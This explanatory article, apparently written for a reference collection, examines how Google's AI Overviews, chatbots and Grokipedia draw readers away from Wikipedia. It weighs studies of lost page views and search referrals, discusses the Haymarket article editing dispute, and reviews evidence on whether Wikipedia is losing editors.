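# Wikipedia and other volunteer-written references in competition with AI answers and AI-written encyclopedias

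## How volunteer-written references are made and kept up

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia that volunteers write and check. It began on January 15, 2001. The Wikimedia Foundation, a nonprofit organisation in San Francisco, hosts it and pays for it with donations, without advertising. Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, also relies on unpaid contributors, though a company owns the site. Both are human-curated references, meaning that people write and dispute the text, with some help from software. Since the chatbot ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, AI systems that learned partly from these sites have answered many of the same questions directly. In October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by a language model.

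The Pew Research Center's *Wikipedia at 25* (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026) gives basic figures for the encyclopedia on its twenty-fifth anniversary. In December 2025 Wikipedia had over 66 million articles in 342 languages (the number of languages has since reached 348), about 7 million of them in English. People opened its articles 1.9 trillion times over the previous ten years, or about 508 million page views a day, excluding bots. Some 600,000 accounts had made at least one edit in the last 30 days. This is a looser test of activity than the usual measure, the active editor, which is a registered account with at least five edits in a month. Wikipedia received 5.7 edits a second in 2024. Bots made nearly 40% of them, so people made roughly 300,000 a day.

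The number of articles in a Wikipedia edition is a poor measure of how much care it gets. The second-largest edition is in Cebuano, a language of the southern Philippines, but few people edit it. It is that large because Lsjbot, a program by the linguist Sverker Johansson, creates articles automatically.

Scholars call an arrangement like Wikipedia a knowledge commons: a body of knowledge that anyone may use and that a community maintains under shared rules. Levine, in a chapter for Charlotte Hess and Elinor Ostrom's book *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons*, compares it to a village common, with knowledge in the place of grass. The comparison soon breaks down. A cow that eats the grass leaves less of it, while a reader leaves an article exactly as it was. (Levine credits Thomas Jefferson with the point: whoever passes on an idea still has it.)

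Reading an encyclopedia does not wear it out, but neglect can make it worse. Strandburg, Frischmann and Madison, in *The Knowledge Commons Framework*, count Wikipedia among their cases and point out that knowledge, unlike the lakes and forests that Ostrom studied, does not exist until someone makes it. Making it uses up time and money, and a volunteer who spends an hour on one article has an hour less for all the others. Strandburg and colleagues also use the word "commons" only for the institution of sharing under rules, not for the text. The distinction matters here because a company can copy all of the text without getting the institution that keeps it accurate.

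### The life of one sentence

On Wikipedia, most checking happens after publication and is done by whoever happens to be watching. For example, in 2009 the article on the Haymarket bombing, in which someone threw a bomb at Chicago police in May 1886, included the statement that the prosecution "did not offer evidence connecting any of the defendants with the bombing". A jury had convicted eight anarchists of conspiracy. A volunteer had added the statement, and every reader could see it as soon as it was saved. The software keeps every earlier version of a page, so editors can quickly undo a change.

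The claim also appeared, in nearly the same words, in a textbook that the labour historian Timothy Messer-Kruse taught from in 2001. One of his students asked what the court had talked about for six weeks if nobody presented any evidence, and he spent years on the question. According to Bowling Green State University's *Wikipedia experience sparks national debate* (2012), he then deleted the line from Wikipedia and gave his reason in the editing log. Within minutes another editor restored it and asked for a reliable source. Messer-Kruse cited trial documents, including verbatim testimony.

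In *Scholars and spin doctors contend with the emergent wikiorder*, a report for Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper The Signpost, Skomorokh (2012) describes how the objections to Messer-Kruse's edits changed. Editors first objected that he had no source, then that he had the wrong kind, because testimony is a primary document and they prefer a historian's published reading of it. In 2011 he came back with his own book on the trial, but his new edit lasted five minutes. This time the objection was "undue weight", under a policy that an article should give each view space in proportion to its support in reliable sources. One editor explained that if every historian but one wrote that the sky was green in 1888, Wikipedia would report that most historians thought it was green and one thought it was blue.

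Messer-Kruse told the story in *The Chronicle of Higher Education* on February 12, 2012. Seton Hall University's *Does Wikipedia Tell the Truth?* dates the first serious discussion from that essay. The discussion took place on the article's talk page, a public page where editors argue about the article's contents. An index of the old threads on Wikipedia lists 17 (presumably comments) for the thread on the essay, 10 for one on how to work in his findings, and 7 for one on whether the essay gave him a conflict of interest. The line was gone from the article by February 27.

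An archived copy of Wikipedia's *Haymarket affair*, with text from before May 2014, describes the prosecution's case more carefully. It states that the prosecution argued the defendants were equally responsible as conspirators because they had failed to discourage the bomber. Its introduction keeps a narrower form of the old claim, that the prosecution produced no evidence that the defendants had *thrown* the bomb. By October 2012, the article also included, as a minority opinion, Messer-Kruse's view that the trial was fair by the standards of its time.

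The original sentence was probably false as written. The archived article itself mentions 118 witnesses, and chemists who testified that the shrapnel resembled bombs from the home of Louis Lingg, one of the eight defendants.

Editors commenting under Skomorokh's report disagreed about who had failed. One thought the outcome was right, because anyone who wants to change the article should change historians' minds first. Another counted about a dozen edits by Messer-Kruse in 2009 and a dozen in 2011, and concluded that he gave up too easily. A third accused a regular editor of treating the page as private property. A fourth had trouble matching Messer-Kruse's story to the edit history, which matters because most retellings rest on his account. At each step, editors checked whether his changes agreed with published historians. This practice presumably keeps many false claims out of the article,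 but it also makes Wikipedia slow to accept a lone expert who is right.

A duller sentence from the same article is perhaps more typical. On October 8, 2012, someone pointed out on Wikipedia's *Talk:Haymarket affair/Archive 3* that the article cited a report on the riot in the New York Herald-Tribune, a newspaper that did not exist until 1924. Within three hours, another editor replied that he didn't have the book the claim came from, but that perhaps someone else did. On May 1, 2014, a third editor deleted the passage, and a fourth found the edit that had added it. Nobody had defended the error, but it stayed in the article for almost nineteen months after it was reported because no one with the book and the time to check it came forward.

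### Readers, editors and donors

Volunteers are usually said to start as readers. Some readers become editors or donors, editors improve the articles, and better articles draw more readers. *The Substantial Interdependence of Wikipedia and Google* (McMahon, Johnson and Hecht, 2017) describes a fear among people close to Wikipedia that this cycle could reverse into a "death spiral", in which fewer visitors lead to fewer edits, new editors and donations, and therefore to worse articles. The story is plausible, but each link is a hypothesis, and any one of them could fail while the others hold.

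People have to visit a page to edit it, so an encyclopedia with no visitors would get no new editors. The effect of losing only some visitors is harder to estimate. nmvg's *The Paradox of Reuse, Language Models Edition* cites a rough 2011 estimate by Benjamin Mako Hill that 99.98% of readers never edit, which leaves one editor for every 5,000 readers. At that rate, if AI answers drew away a million readers at random, Wikipedia would lose about 200 people who edit.

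But some visitors are surely more likely to leave than others. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) notes that most visitors want something shallow, such as a quick fact, and that a chatbot may serve them better. Contributors have other motives, such as enjoying the work and wanting to give something back. If the people who leave only wanted quick facts, the number of lost editors could be close to zero. If editors tend to start out as casual visitors who spot a mistake, the number could be the full 200, or more if some existing editors lose heart as their audience shrinks.

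The step from reader to donor looks better supported, at least for the years when McMahon and colleagues were writing. Wikipedia then got almost 60% of its revenue through donation banners on its pages, and those banners raise money only when people load them. The Haymarket case makes it hard to doubt that editors improve articles, although some editors also kept an improvement out of that article.

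The weakest link may be the last one, from better articles to more readers, because many readers choose whatever Google puts at the top rather than seeking out Wikipedia. McMahon and colleagues logged the browsing of 22 people, mostly students, for two to three weeks, and found that 84.5% of their 298 visits to Wikipedia came from a Google search. Eighteen of the 22 said they always arrived through a search engine. If that holds more widely, a better article gains readers only to the extent that search engines show it to them.

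Older evidence also suggests that a reference can have many readers and still be unsure of having enough volunteers. Around 2013, MIT Technology Review described Wikipedia as in trouble and went straight on to discuss its volunteer workforce, although readers were opening 10 billion pages a month on the English edition alone.

### What the licence allows

Wikipedia's volunteers publish under a licence called CC BY-SA (Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike). Anyone may copy and change the text if they credit the source and put the same licence on the result. The permission covers commercial use, as Portulans Institute's *What Wikipedia Can Teach Us About Innovation* notes. A publisher could print the Haymarket article between advertisements and pay the volunteers nothing, but could not rewrite the article and then forbid others to copy the new version. The share-alike condition is meant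 to prevent such enclosure, and *Digital commons* makes avoiding it part of the definition of an online commons.

The licence's limits matter for AI because copyright protects wording but not facts, so someone who restates an article in new words may not have to credit it. Wikipedians also rely on this freedom. *Uniting and reigniting critical Wikimedia research* (Jankowski et al., 2025) describes them summarising and paraphrasing knowledge from works under restrictive copyright and giving the result away. Wikidata, the sister project that stores facts as structured data, uses a looser licence (CC0) that doesn't require anyone to name the source. Neither licence requires people who copy the material to send readers back to the original site.

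### Google's information boxes and the paradox of reuse

Google was already copying in this way before chatbots existed. In 2012 it introduced the Knowledge Graph, a database of facts initially drawn partly from Wikipedia, and began to show boxes on its results pages that summarised a subject or answered a question directly. In 2015 Dario Taraborelli, then head of research at the Wikimedia Foundation, described a "paradox of reuse" in which Wikipedia's content makes other services more useful, and those services then reduce the need to visit Wikipedia. The Signpost (2021) printed the account of a volunteer who found a sentence they had typed and dates they had added in a Google box on the Tatar scholar Rizaeddin bin Fakhreddin. The box linked to Wikipedia but did not indicate that an unpaid person had done the work.

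McMahon and colleagues tested the paradox in an experiment with 224 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks. They gave each person seven things to look up on Google. For some participants, chosen at random, a browser extension silently removed the boxes that drew on Wikipedia and left the ordinary links in place. Among searches where Google had offered both a Wikipedia link and such a box, 20.5% led to a visit to Wikipedia when the box was removed, compared with 11.1% when it was showing. The boxes therefore cut Wikipedia's visits from these searches by nearly half.

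The boxes also made it less clear where the facts came from. When participants were asked where they had found their answer, the share naming Google rose from 9% without the boxes to 52% with them, while the share naming Wikipedia fell from 34% to 22%.

This is good evidence that a box reduces visits to Wikipedia, but it is little evidence about Wikipedia's fate. Participants mostly did assigned tasks on desktop computers, and the earlier study of the 22 people's everyday browsing pointed the same way but was inconclusive. The Wikimedia Foundation's own data from August 2015 showed Google's share of Wikipedia's traffic rising slightly. McMahon and colleagues also did not study whether fewer visits led to fewer edits or donations. In the decade after Taraborelli's talk, the English edition grew from 4.6 million to 6.9 million articles. That does not look like a death spiral, but article counts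 hardly ever fall and would be among the last things to show one.

In remarks to The Washington Post, reprinted in The Signpost's *Wikimedia's Dario Taraborelli quoted on Google's Knowledge Graph in The Washington Post* (2016), Taraborelli also objected that boxes without sources undermine people's ability to verify what they read. Vincent and Pham, in *How we can understand, and react to, the complicated impacts of AI*, think the search-engine version of the paradox could have been fixed fairly simply by restoring the credit and making it more visible. That seems right for readers who want to check a fact, but it is less clear that credit brings visitors. Many of the boxes in the experiment carried a small citation, and visits still fell.

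### Three ways AI competes for the same readers

The AI Overview, the AI answer that Google shows above its ordinary search results, is the closest to the old boxes. A language model writes it for each question, so it can handle questions that no stock panel would have covered. It may still link to Wikipedia, inside the answer or below it. A user who is satisfied with the answer doesn't open any links, which makes it a zero-click search.

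A chatbot does away with the results page. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) predicts that this will make the paradox of reuse much worse, since a model can take in a site's text during training and later reproduce the information without indicating its source. Vincent and Pham recall that the first chatbots showed no links at all. Later ones search the web and cite pages, which brings back the search engine's old problems of which sources to name and how visibly. Seets and colleagues put automated visits to Wikipedia in 2025, including those from AI bots and other crawlers (programs that download pages in bulk), at more than 88 billion. Human page views averaged about 185 billion a year over the decade.

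Grokipedia is a rival encyclopedia, with full articles on their own web pages. To take readers from Wikipedia, it has to attract them through its reputation or its place in search results. It also relies on Wikipedia's volunteers. Gildersleve (2025), in *Grokipedia falls flat, but AI is already rewriting Wikipedia's future*, reports that much of Grokipedia's content comes straight from Wikipedia. The CC BY-SA licence permits this if Grokipedia credits the source and shares the material under a matching licence.

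Vincent and Pham distinguish between two causes covered by the word "paradox", reuse without credit and competition for people's attention. The competition would remain even if every AI company credited every source, or if a model had not been trained on any Wikipedia text, because a reader who gets a good answer elsewhere doesn't need to visit Wikipedia.

Some people see no harm in this, because if the new tool is better, the old site may as well decline. Vincent and Pham agree that the tools are useful and that, for now, companies sell access cheaply enough for the public to benefit. But they worry that a company can raise its prices or withdraw its product at any time, whereas the text of a commons stays open to everyone. *Good Question!* (2026) leaves open whether AI will always need new human writing, but observes that a fall in participation would hurt the people who still use these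 sites either way.

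## How many readers Wikipedia has lost, and how many to AI answers

In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human page views of Wikipedia were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. The Pew Research Center's anniversary report repeats the figure and adds that the Foundation attributed the fall to generative AI and AI search summaries. Other counts give a loss of 9% since 2016, 23% since 2022, or 26% since the late 2010s. All of these figures may be roughly right, since they cover different pages and years and count different kinds of events. None of them alone shows how many readers left because of AI.

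### Bots that passed for readers

The Foundation found the 8% fall while correcting an error in how its software separates page views by people from those by bots. Until then, the human total had seemed steady. In May 2025, traffic from Brazil jumped. Marshall Miller of the Foundation, cited in Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*, explained that the new visitors were bots imitating people. When the Foundation tightened its detection rules and recounted, it found a decline instead of growth. According to Storyboard18's *Wikipedia reports 8% fall in human traffic amid rise of AI search*, disguised bots had produced much of the unusually high traffic in both May and June.

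The correction may slightly exaggerate the fall, because the Foundation's chart, as Computing reproduces it, has revised figures only from April 2025 onwards. Any disguised bots that loaded pages in 2024 are still counted in that year's total. The size of the exaggeration depends on how many there were, which is hard to know because they were designed to avoid detection.

### Nine years of page views

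In *Wikipedia at 25: A Wake-Up Call* (2026), Christophe Henner, a former chair of the Wikimedia Foundation's board, compared yearly page views for Wikipedia and all its smaller sister sites combined. Excluding known bots, views fell 9%, from 194 billion in 2016 to 177 billion in 2025.

This and the Foundation's figure together suggest a late and rather sudden fall. If the 8% drop applied to all of 2025 and every project, the total for 2024 was about 192 billion, and nearly all of the nine-year loss came in the last year. This is a rough inference. Henner describes a less steady decline, with a 25% spike in April 2020, when the pandemic kept people at home, and another decline under way by 2022. Hidden bots may also have inflated the totals for the years just before 2025.

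Henner thinks even the flat years were bad news, because the number of internet users grew from 3.3 billion to 6.0 billion during them. Page views per internet user therefore halved, from about 59 a year to about 30. If views had grown as fast as the number of internet users, the projects would now get 355 billion a year. That standard is demanding because many of the new users live in countries such as India and Nigeria. Wikipedia has little to offer in some of their languages (the Hindi edition has 160,000 articles for 600 million speakers), so some of the missing readers never had much of it to read.

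The 23% figure comes from Similarweb, which estimates websites' traffic from outside. According to the underlying numbers in DataReportal's *Digital 2025*, wikipedia.org had more than 165 million visits a day in March 2022 and fewer than 128 million in March 2025, a loss of over 1.1 billion visits a month.

Someone who opens five articles in one sitting makes one visit and five page views, so if the readers Wikipedia lost mostly came to look up a single fact, visits would fall faster than page views. The timing of the two declines also differs. Similarweb's was complete by March 2025, before the months in which the Foundation found its 8% decline, while the Foundation's totals look fairly flat until 2024. Either visits and page views followed different trends, or undetected bots hid part of the decline in the Foundation's counts, or Similarweb's estimates are off. The published figures aren't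 enough to tell which.

### Which articles lost their readers

The newest figures come from *Wikipedia's traffic drop* (Villa, 2026), which sampled 5,000 articles from a list of about 40,000 "vital" subjects that Wikipedia's editors maintain. Average monthly page views for those articles in eight languages were 26% lower from April 2025 to March 2026 than from 2016 to 2019.

That is almost three times Henner's figure, and the choice of articles probably explains much of the gap. The vital list covers the subjects of a printed encyclopedia. The overall total also includes articles about current news and films. The Pew Research Center's list of the most-viewed English pages of the decade includes Donald Trump, Elon Musk and a list of Marvel films. In Villa's sample, too, articles about people held up well, as did geography, with losses below 10% in half of the languages. Mathematics, the physical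 sciences and technology lost between 43% and 85%. The order of the topics was nearly the same in all eight languages.

Villa thinks AI is probably the biggest reason for the decline, since a student who is stuck on an equation can now have a chatbot explain it step by step. But his comparison starts from a period that ended almost three years before ChatGPT appeared, so the decline may also include the effects of anything else that happened in between. English also lost the least, 15%, even though English speakers have taken to chatbots in huge numbers and the models work best in their language. Spanish and Portuguese lost the most, over 50%, and Villa has no tested explanation.

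Some Spanish-language editors suspect that Google ranks their articles lower because they are out of date. Villa checked whether recently edited articles kept more of their readers. In English, the most recently edited tenth of articles lost about 7% of its views, while the least recently edited tenth lost 34%. In Japanese, the gap was one percentage point. The English gap is hard to interpret because editors may prefer to work on articles that people are still reading.

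### Video and the habits of younger readers

Miller named two causes: AI answers and social media, where people increasingly look for information in videos. Henner argues that AI accelerated the decline but isn't its underlying cause. He thinks long written articles poorly suit younger people, who scroll rather than search. He notes that phones' share of Wikimedia traffic rose from 62% in 2016 to 74% in 2025, and that people on phones have shorter sessions and expect faster answers.

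This is plausible, and it would help explain why page views per internet user were falling long before 2022. It explains a sudden drop in 2025 less well. Video and AI spread during the same years and to many of the same people, so totals alone don't show how much each contributed. Separating their effects requires comparing a place where AI answers had arrived with a similar place where they had not.

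### English articles against the same articles in German and French

Google made AI Overviews a standard part of search in the United States in May 2024, but only began to do so in the European Union in early 2025. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, used this delay for a difference-in-differences estimate, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. The affected group was English Wikipedia, which gets about 40% of its traffic from the United States. The unaffected group was the same articles in German and French. German Wikipedia gets about 77% of its traffic from Germany, and French Wikipedia gets the same share from France.

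Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan counted search referrals, the visits that arrive through a link on a search engine's results page, rather than all page views. The Wikimedia Foundation publishes these counts monthly for each article. They combine all outside search engines, but Google has about 90% of the market. Matching articles across languages produced 499,927 English–German pairs and 530,873 English–French pairs, covering December 2023 to December 2024.

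The Foundation withholds any monthly count below ten. When an article's count fell below ten after April 2024, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan entered ten for the English version and zero for the German or French one, so that any error would bias the result against finding a loss in English. Other ways of filling in the missing counts gave nearly identical results.

Their equation is

$$E[R_{i,l,m}] = \exp(\alpha_{i,l} + \delta_m + \beta \times \text{English}_l \times \text{Post}_m)$$

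Here $R_{i,l,m}$ is the number of search referrals to article *i* in language *l* during month *m*, and $E$ denotes the expected value. The term $\alpha_{i,l}$ is that article's usual level in that language, so the model compares each article with its own past. The term $\delta_m$ captures anything that raised or lowered traffic in both languages in a given month. $\text{English}_l$ equals 1 for English articles and 0 for the others, and $\text{Post}_m$ equals 1 from May 2024 onwards and 0 before. Their product is 1 only for English articles after the launch, so $\beta$ measures how far referrals to those articles departed from what the rest of the equation predicts.

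The model's terms are inside an exponential, so their effects multiply instead of adding. The German comparison gave a $\beta$ of −0.0561. Since exp(−0.0561) is about 0.9455, English articles lost 5.45% of the search referrals they would otherwise have had. The French comparison gave a $\beta$ of −0.0494, or a loss of 4.82%.

One can check both results by hand from the average number of monthly referrals per article:

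| Edition | December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (pairs with German) | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |
| English (pairs with French) | 4,305 | 3,625 | −15.8% |
| French | 578 | 511 | −11.5% |

English referrals in the German pairs fell to 84.3% of their earlier level, and German referrals to 89.2%. Dividing the first percentage by the second gives 94.55% again. German articles lost almost 11% of their search traffic while AI Overviews were not yet a standard feature in Germany, so AI Overviews do not explain that part of the fall. Some of it must be seasonal, since the later period includes the summer, and some may be due to people moving to video or chatbots.

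### How far to trust the comparison

The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without AI Overviews, English traffic would have risen and fallen in proportion to German and French traffic. This can't be tested directly, so Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan looked at the months before the launch. The English series moved closely with the other two until May 2024, then dropped, and generally stayed lower for the rest of the year.

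They also compared English with Japanese articles and ran the same checks as for the other two comparisons. They tested for a steady drift between the two languages before May and found about 0.2% a month, too little to distinguish from zero. Month by month, the gaps were small before the launch and large after it. To see whether an existing drift could explain the later fall, they fitted a line to the early gaps and extended it forward, and about 14% of English traffic was still missing. Finally, they tested how far the result depended on assuming that the two languages would otherwise have moved together. The loss stayed clear of zero as long as the languages drifted apart by no more than half as much as they had at their worst before May, which is a fairly small allowance.

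The Japanese comparison put the loss at 16.5%, three times the loss in the German and French comparisons. It runs only to July 2024, presumably because Google brought AI Overviews to Japan soon afterwards. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan treat it as a robustness check, but it supports the direction of the effect more than its size. Unless the loss shrank sharply after July, readership in at least one of the comparison languages must have changed for unrelated reasons.

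Summer is a likely source of error, because all the data from before the launch fall between December and April. If English traffic drops more than German or Japanese traffic every June, for instance because American schools close earlier, the method would count that drop as an effect of AI Overviews. Tests on winter and spring months could not reveal this error, which would be largest in a window from May to July. Data from an earlier summer would help a good deal.

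Other errors could hide some of the loss. For example, the American presidential election of November 2024 probably sent extra readers to English articles. A loss of around 5% looks believable, but the uncertainty is wider than the gap between 4.82% and 5.45%.

### From 5% to 100 million visits

To estimate the visits lost, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan averaged the German and French coefficients and got −0.0527, a loss of 5.14%. The English articles in their samples received about 1.852 billion search referrals a month between May and December 2024. That figure already includes the loss, so without AI Overviews the traffic would have been that number divided by 0.9486, or about 1.952 billion. The difference is roughly 100 million visits a month. At that rate, English Wikipedia would lose 1.2 billion visits a year.

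This loss is just under 1% of the more than 130 billion page views that Wikipedia as a whole gets each year. The real loss was probably somewhat larger, because the samples leave out every English article that has no German or French counterpart, and a reader who arrives from Google may go on to open several more pages.

### Why an earlier version of the paper put the loss at 15%

In an early 2026 version of the same paper, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan reported a loss of about 15%. That version used daily page views from all sources, 52,262 popular articles, and different comparison languages (Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese). The most important change between the versions is probably in the arithmetic.

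The earlier version's main estimate compared changes in the number of views, while the later version's compares percentage changes. English articles in the old data averaged about 1,458 views a day and the comparison articles about 144. If both had lost 10% because of the season, English articles would have lost about 146 daily views and the comparison articles about 14. Subtracting one loss from the other would leave a gap of about 131 views, or 9% of English traffic, even though AI played no part.

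Two calculations support this explanation. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan had tried a proportional model on the old data as a side check, and it gave a loss of only 3.5%. The old subtraction method also still gives a large loss on the new data. In the table above, English articles lost 663 referrals each and German ones 68, and the difference of 595 is 14% of the English starting level. The proportional method gives 5% on the same data, and it is much the better choice when one group has almost seven times as much traffic as the other.

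The earlier version also estimated the loss by topic, and found the largest drop for culture (19.6%) and the smallest for science and mathematics (7.4%). Villa's long-run figures show nearly the reverse. The topic estimates came from the subtraction method, so a proper reanalysis may change them. If it confirmed them, something other than AI Overviews would have to explain why people read less about mathematics, and chatbots would be an obvious candidate.

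### An experiment that removed AI Overviews

A comparison between languages cannot rule out the effects of other events in the same months. Agarwal and Sen (2026) raised this objection to Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, and ran a randomized experiment instead. Their experiment resembles McMahon and colleagues' inconclusive study of Google's information boxes in the everyday searches of 22 people, but it is far larger.

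In January 2026, the researchers recruited 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer and had each install a browser extension. For 374 people, chosen at random, the extension removed AI Overviews from Google's results page and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another 396 saw Google as usual. The remaining 295 got AI Mode, in which Google replaces the results page with a chatbot.

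The extension recorded whether Google had tried to show an AI Overview, even when the extension then deleted it, so Agarwal and Sen could compare the same kind of search with and without one. Google tried to show an AI Overview on about 42% of searches. On those searches, people clicked through to an outside website 0.38 times per search when they saw the AI Overview and 0.61 times when it was hidden. With the AI Overview, 72% of these searches were zero-click, compared with 54% without it. On all other searches, the extension changed nothing, and the two groups behaved about the same.

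These first figures amount to 38% fewer clicks and 33% more zero-click searches. *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026), a revised analysis presented at a seminar in July, gives 39.8% and 34.5%. Clicks on advertisements did not change in either version.

The effect came almost entirely from AI Overviews at the top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them. In those searches, people clicked about half as often when they saw the overview (0.32 times per search, against 0.60 when they didn't). AI Overviews further down made no difference. Google decides where to place them, so the difference between positions could partly reflect the kind of question. Among the ordinary links, the first result lost the most clicks, followed by the second and third, which hurts Wikipedia because it often ranks near the top.

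At the end of the two weeks, Agarwal and Sen asked participants how satisfied they were with Google, how good the information was, and how easily they had found it. The answers were virtually identical in the two groups. Over 95% had not noticed any change or weren't sure. Agarwal and Sen conclude that AI Overviews take traffic from websites without a measurable benefit to the people searching. But a one-to-five rating of two weeks of searching could easily miss a few seconds saved on each question. Still, if people valued AI Overviews highly, more of them would probably have noticed that the overviews were gone.

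People in the AI Mode group clicked even less, about 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.52 for ordinary Google with AI Overviews left in place. But this result is only suggestive, because so many of them dropped out. Some also installed other extensions to avoid AI Mode, and those who stayed until the end were less satisfied than people in the other groups.

Pew had found a similar gap in July 2025 in an observational study of nearly 900 American adults, which Tech-Now's *Google AI Overviews Slash Click-Through Rates Almost in Half* describes. Participants clicked an ordinary result on 8% of search pages with an AI Overview and 15% of those without one. They clicked a link inside the AI Overview 1% of the time. They ended their session after 26% of pages with an AI Overview and 16% of those without one.

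The experiment suggests that the difference Pew found is mostly not due to AI Overviews appearing on easy questions, where people might not have clicked a result anyway. With AI Overviews hidden, searches that would have had one averaged 0.61 clicks, compared with 0.66 for all other searches.

UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites a much-quoted estimate that as many as 68% of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to another website. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, the share was 60% with AI Overviews and 50% without them, so most of the searches that ended without a click would have done so even without AI Overviews.

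### How 40% and 5% can both be true

Agarwal and Sen's 40% applies to a search on which an AI Overview appears. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's 5% applies to all search traffic to English Wikipedia, and most of that traffic never met one. A rough calculation connects the two. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, Google handles about 90% of searches, 42% of searches in the experiment triggered an AI Overview, and each of those lost 39.8% of its clicks:

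$$0.40 \times 0.90 \times 0.42 \times 0.398 \approx 0.06$$

The predicted loss is 6%, close to the measured 5%. The calculation assumes that Wikipedia loses clicks at the same rate as other websites, that searches leading to it trigger AI Overviews as often as other searches, and that people behave the same way on phones as on desktop computers. It also assumes that nobody outside the United States saw AI Overviews in 2024, and that Google showed them as often in 2024 as in 2026.

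The last two assumptions are probably both wrong, and correcting them would move the prediction in opposite directions. Google had extended AI Overviews to more than 100 countries by early 2025, so some English readers elsewhere saw them before the end of 2024. But AI Overviews were probably rarer in 2024. If they appeared half as often, the prediction drops to 3%.

So 5% is not suspiciously small, and may be a little high. Wikipedia may be more exposed than the average website, because many people visit it for a quick fact and its links appear where the losses are greatest. Or part of the 5% may have another cause, such as the summer dip.

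The same kind of arithmetic gives a rough size for what the effect could have become since. Over all searches, with or without an AI Overview, people who saw Google as usual clicked 0.52 times per search, about 19% less than the 0.64 clicks of people whose AI Overviews were hidden. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite industry estimates that 70–80% of Wikipedia's traffic comes from search. If every country had AI Overviews on the American scale of 2026, and Wikipedia were affected as much as other sites, it would lose about 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.19, or 13%, of all its traffic.

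That is more than the 8% fall that the Foundation reported for 2025. AI Overviews could therefore account for the entire fall, even if video and people who now ask a chatbot instead of opening Google contributed nothing. But this is an upper estimate, and it assumes conditions that did not quite exist in 2025. The loss that Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan measured in 2024 was about 1% of Wikipedia's yearly page views. The share of the 2025 fall that AI Overviews caused could lie almost anywhere between these two estimates.

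### Google's reply

Google denies that AI Overviews hurt websites. According to Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's summary of its position, the Overviews make searching easier, leave people more satisfied and link them to helpful pages, so total search activity and traffic may even grow. In August 2025 the company advertised "more queries and higher quality clicks" in the title of a post.

The idea is plausible. Publishers made similar complaints about Google News, and the evidence mostly went against them. Other publishers got less traffic when Google News dropped Associated Press articles, and Spanish publishers lost visitors while the service was unavailable in Spain, because Google News had been sending them readers. But unlike a list of headlines, an AI Overview can answer the reader's question on the search page.

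The experiment found no clear support for either of Google's promises. People who saw AI Overviews did not search noticeably more often than those who didn't. The difference was about 5 searches out of 98 over two weeks, well within chance. In an article for ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen report that the groups also did not differ in how long people stayed on a website after clicking or how often they left it at once, so the clicks that remained were no better than before. Links inside AI Overviews supplied only about 8% of all clicks.

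Two weeks may be too short for people to change how often they search, and a study of desktop users doesn't show what happens on phones. AI Overviews may also affect websites differently. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan mention a study in which Reddit's communities gained comments after AI Overviews began to feature them. Wikipedia's search traffic fell, although it would seem well placed to gain in the same way because it is among the sources that AI-written summaries cite most often.

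## Whether Wikipedia is losing its editors

When the Wikimedia Foundation announced the fall in page views, it warned that fewer visits might mean fewer volunteers, as 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* reported. Figures on whether this is already happening conflict, largely because people count three different things. New registrations are the accounts created in a month, including those never used to edit. Active editors are the accounts with at least five edits in a month. Total edits measure work rather than people, and one person with a fast tool can make thousands.

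### The decline that began in 2007

The number of active editors on English Wikipedia peaked at 54,510 in March 2007. According to ITPro's *Wikipedia says editor numbers are 'stable'*, it then fell to about 40,000 and stayed there for the next year and a half. This 27% decline happened more than a decade before ChatGPT was released.

The first big public argument about this decline arose partly because the two sides counted editors differently. In late 2009, The Wall Street Journal published research by Felipe Ortega, who found that 49,000 editors had left in the first three months of that year, compared with 4,900 a year earlier. Ortega counted anyone who had made a single edit as an editor, which gave him about five million. The Foundation required five edits and counted one million. Ortega also treated a person's last edit as the date they left, so by autumn, someone who edits once a year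 and last did so in January would be counted as having quit in January. The method therefore tends to overcount departures shortly before the data end. Erik Moeller and Erik Zachte of the Foundation replied that every month some people stopped writing and new people replaced them, and that growth in other languages had kept the total steady.

*The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2013) gives the best-known explanation for the decline in editors on the English Wikipedia. As Wikipedia became popular it attracted more vandalism, and volunteers built software that let one person review and undo other people's edits in seconds. Halfaker and colleagues rated samples of newcomers by hand and found that the share who edited in good faith had not changed since 2006. But from 2007, other editors were more likely to undo good-faith newcomers' work,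 and newcomers whose first edits were rejected were less likely to stay. The community's rules had also become so settled that newcomers had little chance of changing them.

Messer-Kruse's first attempts to correct the Haymarket article, in 2009, fit this account fairly well. The study is observational, so some of the newcomers who left after a rejection might have left anyway. But a shortage of readers is an unlikely explanation for the decline, because Wikipedia's audience was still growing while the English edition was losing editors.

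### Registrations and edits since 2016

Henner argues that the supply of new contributors is now "collapsing even faster" than readership. His figures cover all Wikimedia projects, and the edits are those that registered people made to content pages:

| Monthly average | 2016 | 2021 | 2025 | Change, 2016–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New registrations | 317,000 | 286,000 | 202,000 | −36% |
| Edits | 15.6 million | 21.6 million | 21.4 million | +37% |

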